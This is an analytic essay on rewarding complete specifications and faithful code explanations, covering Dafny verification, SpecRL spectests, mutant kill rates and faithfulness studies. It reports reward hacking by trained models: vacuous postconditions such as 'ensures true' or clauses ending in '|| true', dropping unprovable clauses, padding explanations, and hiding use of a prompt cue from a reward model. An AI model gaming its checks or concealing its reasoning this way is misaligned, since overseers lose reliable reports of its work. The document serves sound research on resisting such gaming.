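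In Dafny, which Microsoft Research introduced in 2010, programmers write conditions next to the code, and the built-in verifier tries to prove that the code meets them for every permitted input. A precondition, marked `requires`, restricts the inputs. A postcondition, marked `ensures`, must hold when the method finishes. Loops usually also need invariants, which hold on every pass and help the verifier find a proof. The verifier sometimes fails to prove a true condition, but it doesn't accept a false one. When one method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's specification, not its body, so a weak specification can block proofs elsewhere in the program.

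### What a proof leaves out

A specification allows an input-output pair if the input violates the precondition or the output satisfies the postcondition, and forbids all other pairs. If Prog is the set of pairs the program can produce and Spec is the set the specification allows, soundness means Prog ⊆ Spec and completeness means Spec ⊆ Prog.

The verifier proves only soundness. The condition `ensures true` allows every input-output pair, so it is sound for every program. The condition `requires false` is also sound for every program, because no input meets it, so the postcondition never applies.

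Most weak specifications are less obvious. *SpecRL* gives the example of a method, Max, that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. One specification requires a non-empty array and ensures that the result is at least as large as every element. The verifier accepts it, but it would also allow Max to return 100 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and it doesn't constrain the result for an empty array. A complete specification also ensures that the result is one of the array's elements, or −1 if the array is empty.

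A reward for passing the verifier therefore has the same gap as the precision reward S/T.

### More proofs, weaker conditions

*Re:Form* trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to Dafny code. Each model first learned by imitating 3,000 examples, then trained on another 4,500 programs with GRPO. In the simplest version, the model earned reward when its output compiled and when the verifier accepted it.

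The models learned to leave out clauses the verifier couldn't prove and to write trivial ones. For the constructor of a game board, one model's postconditions included `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`. For a method that rewrites arithmetic expressions, a model wrote a condition about every item in the result and ended it with `|| true`, which makes the whole condition always true.

To counter this, the researchers added a reward based on a reference specification that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for each program. The verifier has to prove two implications:

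1. reference precondition ⇒ generated precondition
2. reference precondition ⇒ (generated postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

The first test checks that the new specification covers at least the same inputs as the reference. The second checks that its postcondition is at least as strong on those inputs. A model can't pass with `ensures true` unless the reference is also trivial. `ensures false` would pass the second test, since a false statement implies everything, but the verifier rejects it for any program that returns a result on a permitted input.

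One program searches a grid for the letter p, which marks a princess. The model trained only on verification wrote that both coordinates of the result lie between −1 and the edge of the grid, which is true but doesn't connect the result to the princess. The model trained with the added reward wrote that the result (−1, −1) means the grid contains no p, and that if neither coordinate is −1, the result points to a p. The reference didn't cover a grid without a princess.

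The table gives results on 512 programs kept out of training. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of outputs that the verifier accepted, and the second is the percentage with a specification at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size (parameters) | Imitation only | Verification reward | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
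| 1.5 billion | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3 billion | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7 billion | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14 billion | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

The verification reward nearly tripled the smallest model's rate of accepted outputs but hardly changed how many of its specifications matched the reference. If only accepted outputs can count as matching, the share of this model's accepted specifications that were as strong as the reference fell from 54% before reinforcement learning to 22% afterwards. For the largest model, it fell from 54% to 40%. Smaller models fail more proofs, so they probably have more to gain from dropping difficult clauses.

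The table also shows that the damage was limited. Even with the verification reward alone, slightly more outputs matched the reference than after imitation. But the training curves show this share falling during training, so a longer run might have lost the gain.

### Rewarding what a specification rules out

The reward in *Re:Form* compares each specification with a reference and gives full credit if it is at least as strong. If the reference is weak, the model gets no extra reward for writing a stronger specification. *SpecRL* (April 2026) replaces this comparison with negative tests, called spectests.

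Before training, a language model proposes inputs for each program, including boundary cases. Running the program on them gives the real outputs. The language model then proposes wrong outputs that an incomplete specification might allow, such as a value that is off by one. The programs are deterministic, so each input has only one possible output, and a complete specification must reject any other. By default, the pipeline asks for five inputs per program and three wrong outputs per input. After it removes duplicates and tests that don't run, about 12 remain.

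A specification that rejects all its spectests may still be incomplete, because the tests may have missed its weaknesses. The researchers therefore had a second model look for impossible outputs that the program's existing specification might still allow, and added tests for them. Producing 58,256 spectests for 5,002 programs cost about $250.

The table shows four spectests applied to two specifications of Max. The weak one, given above, requires a non-empty array. The stronger one drops that requirement and adds a guarantee that the result for a non-empty array is one of its elements.

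| Input | Real output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | allows | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | allows | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | allows | allows |

The weak specification scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4, although the verifier accepts both. Adding the rule for empty arrays would bring the score to 4/4.

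During training, an output earns 0.05 if it contains a usable Dafny file, another 0.15 if the file compiles, and another 0.30 if the verifier accepts it. An accepted file also earns 0.50 multiplied by the share of spectests rejected. The weak specification of Max earns 0.625, the stronger one 0.875 and the complete one 1.00.

Another example, the method findItem, shows why a graded score can help. The method returns true if a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference specification requires a match whenever the method returns true but places no condition on false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. This specification rejects only two of eight spectests. A model trained with the reference-based reward added that the method must return true if the first item matches. The resulting specification was stronger than the reference and earned full credit, but rejected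 only five of the eight spectests. The model trained on spectests wrote that the method returns true exactly when some item matches, which rejects all eight.

### Zero for empty specifications

*SpecRL* gives no reward for output that changes the original code or contains an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a condition without proof. Either would let the model avoid the task by verifying an easier program or assuming what it should prove.

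The other is output with vacuous conditions such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Such a specification would reject no spectests, but the verifier would accept it. Without the penalty it would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns only 0.20. The researchers were concerned that the model would settle on empty specifications and need many updates to find informative ones again.

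The published reward weights show how strong this incentive could be. Suppose seven of the eight outputs in a GRPO group are serious attempts that fail verification and the eighth is `ensures true`. Without the penalty, the empty specification gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the serious attempts get −0.4 each. With the penalty, the signs reverse. More generally, if a complete specification passes the verifier with probability p, attempting one earns 0.20 + 0.80p on average. That exceeds 0.50 only if p is above 0.375.

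The models started from the imitation-trained checkpoints of *Re:Form*, which had passed the verifier 34 to 53% of the time on similar programs at the sizes used here. Those passes include weak specifications, so complete ones probably passed less often, and many programs may have fallen below the threshold. The ablations include no run without the penalty, so nobody has measured how many empty specifications it prevented.

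The penalty also leaves room for conditions that are only slightly less trivial. A filter for `ensures true` would miss `500 <= 5000`, a clause that ends in `|| true`, or the statement that a list's length is at least zero. The models in *Re:Form* produced all three kinds even though they had no ban to avoid. Under the reward above, each would still earn 0.50 if the verifier accepted it. Other outputs in the group earn more if they verify and also reject some spectests, so the problem is most serious for programs where the model rarely gets an informative specification past the verifier.

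A designer could instead give zero reward to any accepted specification that rejects no spectests. This rule would catch an empty condition however the model wrote it, but it would depend on good spectests. For Max, the true condition that the result is at least −1 rejects none of the four spectests, even though it rules out a result of −2.

### Gains and ablations

The main test set contains 232 programs from programming contests, none of which the models trained on. These programs are longer and combine several methods. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per program. Completeness here means the share of spectests rejected.

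| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.21% | 21.35% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reference | 14.22% | 19.98% |
| Reinforcement learning with spectests | 16.81% | 27.00% |

Training with spectests improved verification success by 49.96% and completeness by 26.46% relative to imitation alone, though each gain was under six percentage points. The model produced an accepted output for 39 of the 232 programs (16.8%), up from 26 (11.2%). GPT-5.1, a much larger general-purpose model, had slightly lower completeness (26.33%) but produced accepted outputs for more programs (22.84%).

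The reward for stronger conditions also increased the number of proofs, even though stronger conditions are harder to prove. The researchers explain this by noting that callers depend on the specifications of the methods they call. If a helper method's specification allows nearly anything, the verifier can't prove much about the code that uses it. Prose explanations have no such dependency, so this benefit would probably not carry over to them unless the reward measured how well readers could use them.

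The ablations used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a single attempt per program. Removing the spectest term lowered completeness from 22.2% to 19.1%, still above the 17.8% from imitation alone. Removing the reward for verification raised completeness to 29.4%, but the verifier accepted fewer of the model's outputs than after imitation. The model had learned to write conditions that rejected impossible program outputs but that it couldn't prove. Some of these conditions may also have rejected real program outputs, and the extreme case, `ensures false`, rejects every spectest because it allows no output at all.

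The completeness figures are higher than the share of accepted outputs, and the result without the verification reward suggests that they include specifications that failed verification. A completeness of 27% therefore doesn't mean that the model correctly described 27% of each program's behavior.

### An older measure and its present use

The idea of scoring a description by the errors it excludes predates these rewards. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, asked language models to turn descriptions of Python functions into assertions, which are conditions that a program can check as it runs. They noted that the assertion `true` is correct for every function, so they also measured a bug-completeness score:

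bug-completeness = faulty versions that violate the assertion / all faulty versions

The faulty versions came from GPT-3.5. The researchers asked it to solve each problem 200 times and kept the wrong solutions, then asked for 200 more with deliberate errors. After they removed duplicates that failed the same tests, a typical problem had 55 faulty versions.

The results show a trade-off between being correct and being informative. Given only the description, GPT-4 wrote assertions that held in 63% of cases, and the correct ones caught 85% of the faulty versions on average. When the prompt asked it to capture just one aspect of the function, 77% of the assertions held, but the correct ones caught only 52%. A reward that counted only correctness would score the second prompt higher.

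Some kinds of assertion were much weaker than others. The researchers classified 900 assertions that GPT-4 had written with the simpler prompt. Nearly half included a check of the result's type, and these caught 27% of the faulty versions on average. Assertions that checked whether part of the result equalled another expression caught 89%, but only 17.5% of the sample contained one. GPT-4 did the translator's job in this study, so translators in claim-to-test rewards may also write many type checks. If a translator tests a claim about a function's values by checking only the result's type, the test will pass for many false claims.

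*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies the same idea to Dafny by changing the code and running the verifier again. If the changed program still verifies, the specification may be too weak. One example is a method that returns the elements two arrays have in common. Its specification requires every returned element to appear in both arrays, but doesn't require the method to return every common element. Deleting the code that collects the elements makes the method always return an empty list, and the verifier still accepts it. The researchers examined 284 undetected changes by hand and identified five weak specifications in real projects.

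Some changes to a program don't affect its behavior, so someone has to check whether an undetected change reveals a real weakness. Altering the output of a deterministic program avoids this problem, because the program can never produce the altered input-output pair. In a small comparison in *SpecRL*, running the spectests as ordinary code was also fast, taking about one second per program, an eighth of the time the verifier needed to decide the same cases.

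By May 2026, researchers were measuring bug-completeness on code from real projects. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, collected 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects, with more than 20 faulty versions per method on average. They count a set of postconditions as correct if it holds in all the method's tests, and as complete if it is correct and every faulty version violates it. With one attempt per method, the two strongest models had these results:

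| Model | Correct | Complete | Complete, as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |

Claude was correct more often than the other model but complete less often, so a reward for correctness alone would rank it higher, while a reward for completeness would rank it lower. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Many errors came from misusing the specification notation. When Zhang and Zhai added a short guide to the prompt, Claude's correctness rate rose to 81.4%, but its completeness rate rose only to 28.3%.

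They also examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions had missed a faulty version. In 78% of them, the conditions on the return value were too weak, and in another 16% the postconditions didn't cover a change to an object's state. Over a third of the cases involved simple return values such as numbers, so complicated data structures don't explain most of the weakness. When Claude received only the code, its complete share also fell with method length, from 38.8% for methods under 20 lines to 7.6% for those of 40 lines or more.

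True but incomplete descriptions are already common among these models, none of which had trained on a reward for correctness in this benchmark. Training on such a reward would therefore have plenty of them to reinforce. Removing half of the machine-written faulty versions changed the average complete share by less than 4%, so the benchmark's scores are stable in that respect. But a model trained against the faulty versions could learn which kinds appear most often, so the scores might not stay stable when used as a reward.

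### From formal conditions to prose

The incentive to make weak claims carries over most directly from specifications to code explanations. A specification writer and an explainer both choose what to claim and can avoid failure by claiming less. This may be even easier for the explainer, because a claim like "returns a list" doesn't need a verifier to prove it.

Dafny checks a claim directly, without a translator whose blind spots a model could exploit. If a model wrote that top_k leaves the caller's list unchanged, the verifier would check that condition rather than a loosely related test. When claims are written in prose, a translator can turn even an honest sentence into the wrong test. Endres and colleagues describe a function that should remove all numbers with duplicates from a list, turning [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 3, 4]. The description doesn't make clear whether one copy of the 2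 should stay, and GPT-4 wrote one assertion for each reading. An explainer could benefit from such ambiguity whenever the translator tends to choose the reading that passes. The Dafny experiments provide no evidence of how often this would happen.

The models left out correct clauses that the verifier couldn't prove, much as an explainer might leave out true claims whose tests often break.

Negative tests could in principle also work for prose. The call top_k([3, 1, 2], 2) returns [3, 2], so a checker could test whether an explanation rules out an altered output such as [2, 3]. Saying that the result is in descending order rules it out, but saying that the function returns a list doesn't. Since the altered outputs are fixed in advance, the explainer couldn't improve its score by making only safe claims. But a language model would have to judge what the explanation rules out, and as in CASCADE,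 it might credit vague prose with information that comes from the function's name.

The spectests in *SpecRL* also alter only return values. An explanation of top_k could rule out every altered output without mentioning that the call reorders the caller's list. To reward mentioning the reordering, the checker would also have to alter the list's state after the call, or use faulty copies of top_k that don't reorder the list.

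Even a perfect completeness score wouldn't make an explanation useful. When Endres and colleagues included the code in the prompt, the average bug-completeness score rose by about 5%, just short of statistical significance. They attribute the rise to assertions that reimplemented the function. Such an assertion excludes every wrong output but gives a reader little help, and the judges in AuXSpec had instructions to reject such conditions. The equivalent in prose would be a line-by-line paraphrase of the code.

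A ban on specific phrases would be even easier to get around in prose than in Dafny. If the checker gave no credit for "returns a list", the explainer could write "the result is a list" or "the output contains zero or more elements". All three would fail a negative test, because none of them rules out the incorrect output [2, 3].

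## Correct claims beside a wrong explanation

Some checkers score claims that a model lists separately from its explanation. Others check each statement but not how the statements connect. Either way, every checked claim can be correct while the explanation misleads its reader. Three studies measured versions of this problem, using small programs, question answering and stories. None of them trained a code explainer with a reward that turns claims into tests, so what follows about such explainers, including all the top_k examples, is inference.

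### Correct labels and unrelated prose

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to write an explanation of a program, followed by labels for 12 properties such as its time complexity, algorithm class and key operation. The training minimized

L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons

L_LM trains the model to predict the next word of its training text, and L_claim trains it to write the correct labels. L_cons trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct labels from the average of the model's internal states over the explanation. It also trains the model so that those states carry the information needed for the prediction. The researchers wanted to know whether this would also make the prose accurate.

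The probe predicted 98.6% of the labels correctly with L_cons and 28.6% without it. The gain was largest for properties with many possible values. Accuracy on the key operation, which has seven, rose from 9.6% to 99.8%. A control model trained on random labels reached 56%, probably by learning which labels are common, so 56% may be a fairer baseline than 28.6%.

The prose explanations did not improve. For selection sort, the model correctly labeled the time complexity as O(n²) (running time grows with the square of the list's length), but its explanation read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the complexity as O(n). It described a Caesar cipher as a search for palindromes and a test for prime numbers as binary search. The prose stated the correct time complexity in about 18% of the reviewed examples, below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. These examples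 come from a repeat run, done because the first run's decoder had garbled the text, and the probe reached 100% in the repeat.

The researchers had deliberately trained the models on programs paired with explanations of other programs, which makes the wrong prose less surprising. In the repeat run, the written labels were also about 98% correct with or without L_cons, so that term doesn't explain their accuracy. The experiment mainly tested whether L_cons could overcome bad training text, and it couldn't. When λ_cons was raised from 1 to 10,000, a score for the accuracy of the prose stayed between 0.20 and 0.30. L_cons had already fallen almost to zero during the first pass through the data, so multiplying it by a larger weight had little effect.

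A model's internal state at each word also depends on the code that came before, so it can encode the right complexity class even when the word describes a different algorithm. When the probe used the model's word probabilities instead of its internal states, its accuracy fell to 55%, about the same as with random labels.

The models had two to four layers or were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The repeat run used only 19 program templates, and the code task involved no reinforcement learning. A current model trained on matching explanations would presumably do much better, so the 18% is weak evidence of how often a real explainer would be wrong.

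Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend reinforcement learning in which a verifier scores the model's claims. If those claims were the labels, these models would have learned almost nothing from the reward, because their labels were already nearly perfect and their prose would have gone unscored. The researchers' preliminary reward for the board game Go likewise scores a model's recommended move, predicted continuation and estimate of who is winning, but not its commentary. In a sample taken before any such training, OpenAI's o4-mini gave wrong colors and positions for the stones on a board that held only four.

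### Reasons that a reward model can't check

Even a reward that covers the whole text can miss a false reason. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts that contained a useful cue and an instruction not to use it. In the Math Book test, the cue was the solution to the problem. In BiasQA, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession and was told not to rely on gender stereotypes.

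A reward model, which is a language model trained to score responses, received only the prompt and the response. In Math Book, it generally gave correct answers high scores, but gave them lower scores if the explanation mentioned using the solution. The model being trained could therefore score highest by using the solution without mentioning it.

The researchers ran the same prompt without the cue to find out whether the cue had influenced the answer. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer matched the cue and changed when the cue was removed, but the explanation didn't mention the cue.

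When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, stereotypical answers in BiasQA rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the bias rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The gap between prompts with and without the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. In Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and acknowledgments fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. BiasQA is stronger evidence that selection favored hidden use of the cue, because the gap in Math Book between prompts with and without the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the reward model must also have picked better answers on prompts without the solution.

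The researchers then trained the model on pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked. As a remedy, they gave the reward model a causal attribution, which is evidence of what influenced the answer. Before scoring each response, they tested whether removing the cue changed the answer. If it did, they added a disclaimer that the model had used the cue. One version added the disclaimer whenever the answer changed, and the other only when the original answer matched the cue and the new one didn't. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations when the model gave its single most likely response.

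| Reward model | Disclaimer | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | None | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | After any change | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | Only if the answer matched the cue | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| 27 billion parameters | None | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| 27 billion parameters | After any change | 28.3% | 10.7% |
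| 27 billion parameters | Only if the answer matched the cue | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Training without the disclaimer clearly increased unfaithful explanations in only one of these four comparisons, BiasQA with the larger reward model. Including majority votes over 16 responses, the disclaimer helped in 14 of 16 comparisons, but the effect in Math Book was small. Ferreira and colleagues added the disclaimer whether or not the explanation already acknowledged the cue, so it discouraged the model from using the cue but gave it no direct incentive to acknowledge using it. The method also needs a version of the prompt without the cue, which is easy to produce in a controlled test but may be hard elsewhere.

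A code explainer describes a program rather than its own reasoning, but it can still give false reasons for what the program does. Suppose it writes that top_k returns scores in descending order because the slice at the end reverses the list. The scores are in descending order, so a test of the order passes, and the decomposer may drop the reason. A checker could test the reason by changing the program, much as Ferreira and colleagues changed the prompt. If it removes the slice, the result is still in descending order, so the stated reason is wrong. The order does change if it removes reverse=True, which is the actual cause. Such edits should often be easier than finding out what influenced a language model, because the explanation names the part of the program to change.

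### True events in the wrong order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of misleading stories. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, who later breaks up with him and goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers built the benchmark by having GPT-4o-mini split summaries of books and television episodes into events. They shuffled the events, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story in the shuffled order. Each of the 1,303 summaries has four misleading versions, with between about 5% and 90% of the event pairs reversed. Human reviewers checked 200 of these versions and found that almost all kept the original events intact.

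The researchers used ROC-AUC to measure how well different checkers separated the correct summaries from the misleading ones. FActScore scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The best of the three sentence-by-sentence checkers scored 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2% when it judged the whole text, so reading everything together helped, but it was still unreliable. Newer models may do better.

The researchers' checker, DoveScore, also compares the order of events. It multiplies the share of correct events by 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. It then combines the result with the share of correct descriptions. DoveScore scored 65.3%, almost 15 points above FActScore but only one point above the whole-text judge. On the versions with the fewest reversed pairs, it scored 57.9%, slightly below a Qwen model that judged the whole text. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes a related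 attack that presents true fragments about a news event as separate posts, in an order that suggests a false story.

An explanation of code can have the same flaw. The explanation "top_k takes the first k scores and sorts them in descending order" names the right operations in the wrong order. For the list [1, 3, 2] with k = 2, this would give [3, 1], but the function returns [3, 2]. If one test checks that the result has two elements and another checks that it is in descending order, both will pass. A test of the whole sentence could fail, so whether the checker catches the error depends on how the decomposer splits the sentence.

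### Checking the text that people read

In all three studies, the score leaves out something the reader relies on. The label scores don't cover the prose, the reward model can't check the reasons, and FActScore doesn't account for the order of events. Only Ferreira and colleagues optimized a model against such a score, so the other two studies show that this gap exists but not that optimization would widen it.

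One remedy is to extract claims only from the text the user sees. The explanation of selection sort makes four claims: that the program computes a sum, makes a single pass, takes O(n) time and needs O(1) memory. Only the memory claim is true. The table lists the explanation's precision reward, S/T, assuming the checker can judge every claim and all the labels are correct.

| What the checker scores | S | T | S/T |
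|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 labels | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Labels and prose together | 13 | 16 | 0.81 |
| The prose alone | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Scoring the labels and the prose together isn't enough, because correct labels can offset errors in the prose. A developer who needs labels could have a separate program derive them from the prose, so that any disagreement between them lowers the score. The decomposer also shouldn't see the code, since it might silently correct a mistake while rewriting the explanation as claims.

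Claims extracted from the prose include the explanation's reasons and the order of its steps only if the decomposer keeps words like "because" and "then". Extracting claims this way also brings back the problem of vague prose.

### Predicting the program's output

A different kind of check asks whether a reader who has only the explanation can predict what the program will do. Researchers already use this kind of test on explanations that language models give for their own answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for judgments such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. Five predictor models then guessed how each model would judge a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The researchers measured the difference with a normalized gain:

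gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it misleads. It ranged from 11% to 37% across the models. Depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

In this test, the predictor would see the function's name, its parameters and the explanation, but not the function's body. Suppose it gets five questions about calling top_k on the list [3, 1, 2]. Four ask for the result when k is 2, 5, 0 and −1, and the fifth asks what the caller's list looks like afterwards. From the name and parameters alone, a predictor might answer the first three correctly but miss the behavior for negative k and the reordered list. If so, the four explanations of top_k score as follows.

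| Explanation | Correct predictions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A: five informative truths, one error about k = 0 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| A without its error | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| B: almost no content | 3 of 5 | 0.00 |
| C: A plus 14 trivial truths | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| D: three truths, one false claim about the caller's list | 3 of 5 | 0.00 |

Padding no longer helps C, and B gets no credit for its one safe claim. D can't benefit from a badly translated test because the checker doesn't translate claims into tests. But D's false claim doesn't lower its score either, because the predictor already predicted that the caller's list would stay unchanged. A false statement lowers this score only if the predictor would otherwise have been right.

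Programs suit this test better than language models in some ways. Qwen3-32B sometimes gave different answers to the same question, and Mayne and colleagues estimate that this alone limited its possible gain to 77.8%. A deterministic program doesn't have this limit, and its output is usually easy to compare with a prediction, whereas applying the measure to free-text answers is still an open problem.

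In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models that answer general questions for reasoning that helped another model, the simulator, predict their answers to changed questions. They added a cue to some prompts, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Training raised the simulator's score by about 35 points on a measure that combined recognizing the cue's influence and avoiding false alarms. With more general changes to the question, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues against an answer.

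The large gain came where the model had something specific to learn. When its reasoning left out a cue's influence, the trained model rewrote the reasoning to state that influence, and the rewritten text became a training example. A code explainer could learn to mention only k = 0 and negative k if the questions always covered them. A developer would need to vary the questions and keep them hidden from the explainer. For the general changes, Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator had to rely on the reasoning. For code, this would mean choosing inputs whose results the predictor can't guess from the function's name.

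An explainer could also exploit this test by copying or closely paraphrasing the code, since a capable predictor could then work out every answer. A limit on length or copied text would make this harder.

The test also does little to check whether an explanation correctly describes how a program works. An explanation of selection sort as "the sum of a list" would fail, but one that called it merge sort would lead to correct predictions of every output, despite having the wrong algorithm and time complexity. To catch such errors, a developer would need a separate check, such as timing the program on increasingly long lists.

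## Which countermeasures stop which exploit

A prediction test rewards an explanation for what a reader can work out from it. Mutants, which are slightly changed copies of a function, allow a similar check without a reader, because a claim that holds for the function but fails for a mutant rules out a possible misunderstanding. The measurements below come from other tasks, and the top_k scores were calculated on invented explanations, so any conclusion about how a countermeasure would work on a trained code explainer is inference.

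### Four mutants of top_k

Suppose the checker runs every test on the original function and on four mutants.

| Mutant | Change | True claims in A that fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | Sorts from smallest to largest | Result order, largest elements, input order, negative k |
| Extra element | Returns scores[:k+1] | Length, negative k |
| Copy | Sorts a copy, so the caller's list stays unchanged | Input order |
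| Absolute value | Returns scores[:abs(k)] | Negative k |

Explanation A kills all four mutants. B kills none, because every mutant still returns a list. C kills the same four as A, and none of its 14 filler claims fails on any mutant. D kills only the ascending and extra-element mutants. The test for D's false claim only compares two return values, and it passes on the original and every mutant.

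The simplest way to use mutants is to multiply S/T by the kill rate, the share of mutants that the explanation kills. If a passed claim kills no mutant, a checker can also drop it from S/T or count it as failed. Claims that fail on the original code always count as failed. The table shows the result of each rule.

| Explanation | Kill rate | S/T × kill rate | Same, dropping claims that kill nothing | Same, counting them as failed |
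|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| A without its error | 4/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4/4 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| A with 14 worked examples | 4/4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D | 2/4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| D with the claim about negative k | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Multiplying by the kill rate removes the advantage of B and D, but padding still helps C beat A. Dropping the claims that kill nothing brings C down to A's score. Tools that infer conditions from a program's behavior have long dropped such claims. *Assertion Inferring Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the condition "x is at least y or x is at most y", which always holds for numbers and so can't expose a faulty program.

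Neither rule stops padding with worked examples. The example "top_k([7, 2, 9], 2) returns [9, 7]" kills both the ascending mutant and the extra-element mutant, so 14 such examples raise A to 0.95 under every rule in the table. A designer could avoid this by giving credit for mutants instead of claims, for example by subtracting 0.25 from the kill rate for each failed claim. A, C and the version with worked examples would then all score 0.75, D would score 0.50, and A without its error would score 1.00. Adding more filler would not change these scores. This rule fixes the list of mutants before the explainer writes anything, as SpecRL does with its negative tests. However, a line-by-line paraphrase of the code would also earn full marks.

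### Padding against an exact checker

A training experiment gives some support for counting uninformative claims as failed. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain decisions by authorization policies, which are rules that allow or block an action. Each decision depends on some of ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features matter to each decision.

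The exact reward combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that matter to the decision, so it is closer to the share of claims that kill a mutant than to S/T. Recall measures how fully the explanation covers a set of features that settles the decision. The researchers also trained models on weaker rewards while scoring every output with the exact one. The recall reward left out precision, and the sufficiency reward measured only how far the cited features together settled the decision.

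| Training reward | Final score on that reward | True score, from 0.731 before training | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, first run | 0.838 | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Exact, second run | 0.905 | 0.905 | 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Recall | 0.974 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Sufficiency, first run | 0.940 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

The models trained without a precision term learned to pad their explanations with features. The explanations cited more features in fewer words, so a length penalty might have missed the problem. In ten further sufficiency runs on a second implementation, the true score always ended below that of a model trained on the exact reward. The difference was much smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.2, and the researchers could not explain why.

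A set of mutants is much less complete than this exact program. For example, the claim that top_k raises a TypeError for a list that mixes numbers and text is true, but it kills none of the four mutants. Adding it to the corrected A would lower the score from 1.00 to 0.83 if uninformative claims count as failed, and leave it at 1.00 if they are excluded. Counting uninformative claims as failed is therefore safe only when the mutants cover most of what readers need to know.

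Arunkumar and colleagues also tested their rewards before training, on texts they had deliberately made accurate, partial, padded or wrong. They measured selection error, the chance that a reward prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half. It was 0.208 for the sufficiency reward and 0.504 for a reward that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Selection error, a reward's tendency to score too high or too low, and a short pilot run together predicted what kind of failure training would produce, but not its severity.

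A designer could do the same for code explanations. Suppose people rank A above C, and C above both B and D. S/T gets all five comparisons wrong. Multiplying by the kill rate leaves only A against C wrong, for a selection error of 0.20. Dropping uninformative claims turns that comparison into a tie, for an error of 0.10. These four texts prove very little because they were invented to expose S/T, but a designer could write a few hundred for real functions before paying for a training run.

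### When the copy mutant is missing

With the claim about negative k, D scores 0.75 because it doesn't kill the copy mutant. Without that mutant, D kills all three that remain, so it scores 1.00 under the dropping rule and beats A's 0.83, even though it still misinforms the reader about the caller's list. If uninformative claims count as failed, A stays just ahead, 0.83 to 0.80, because the misdirected test kills nothing.

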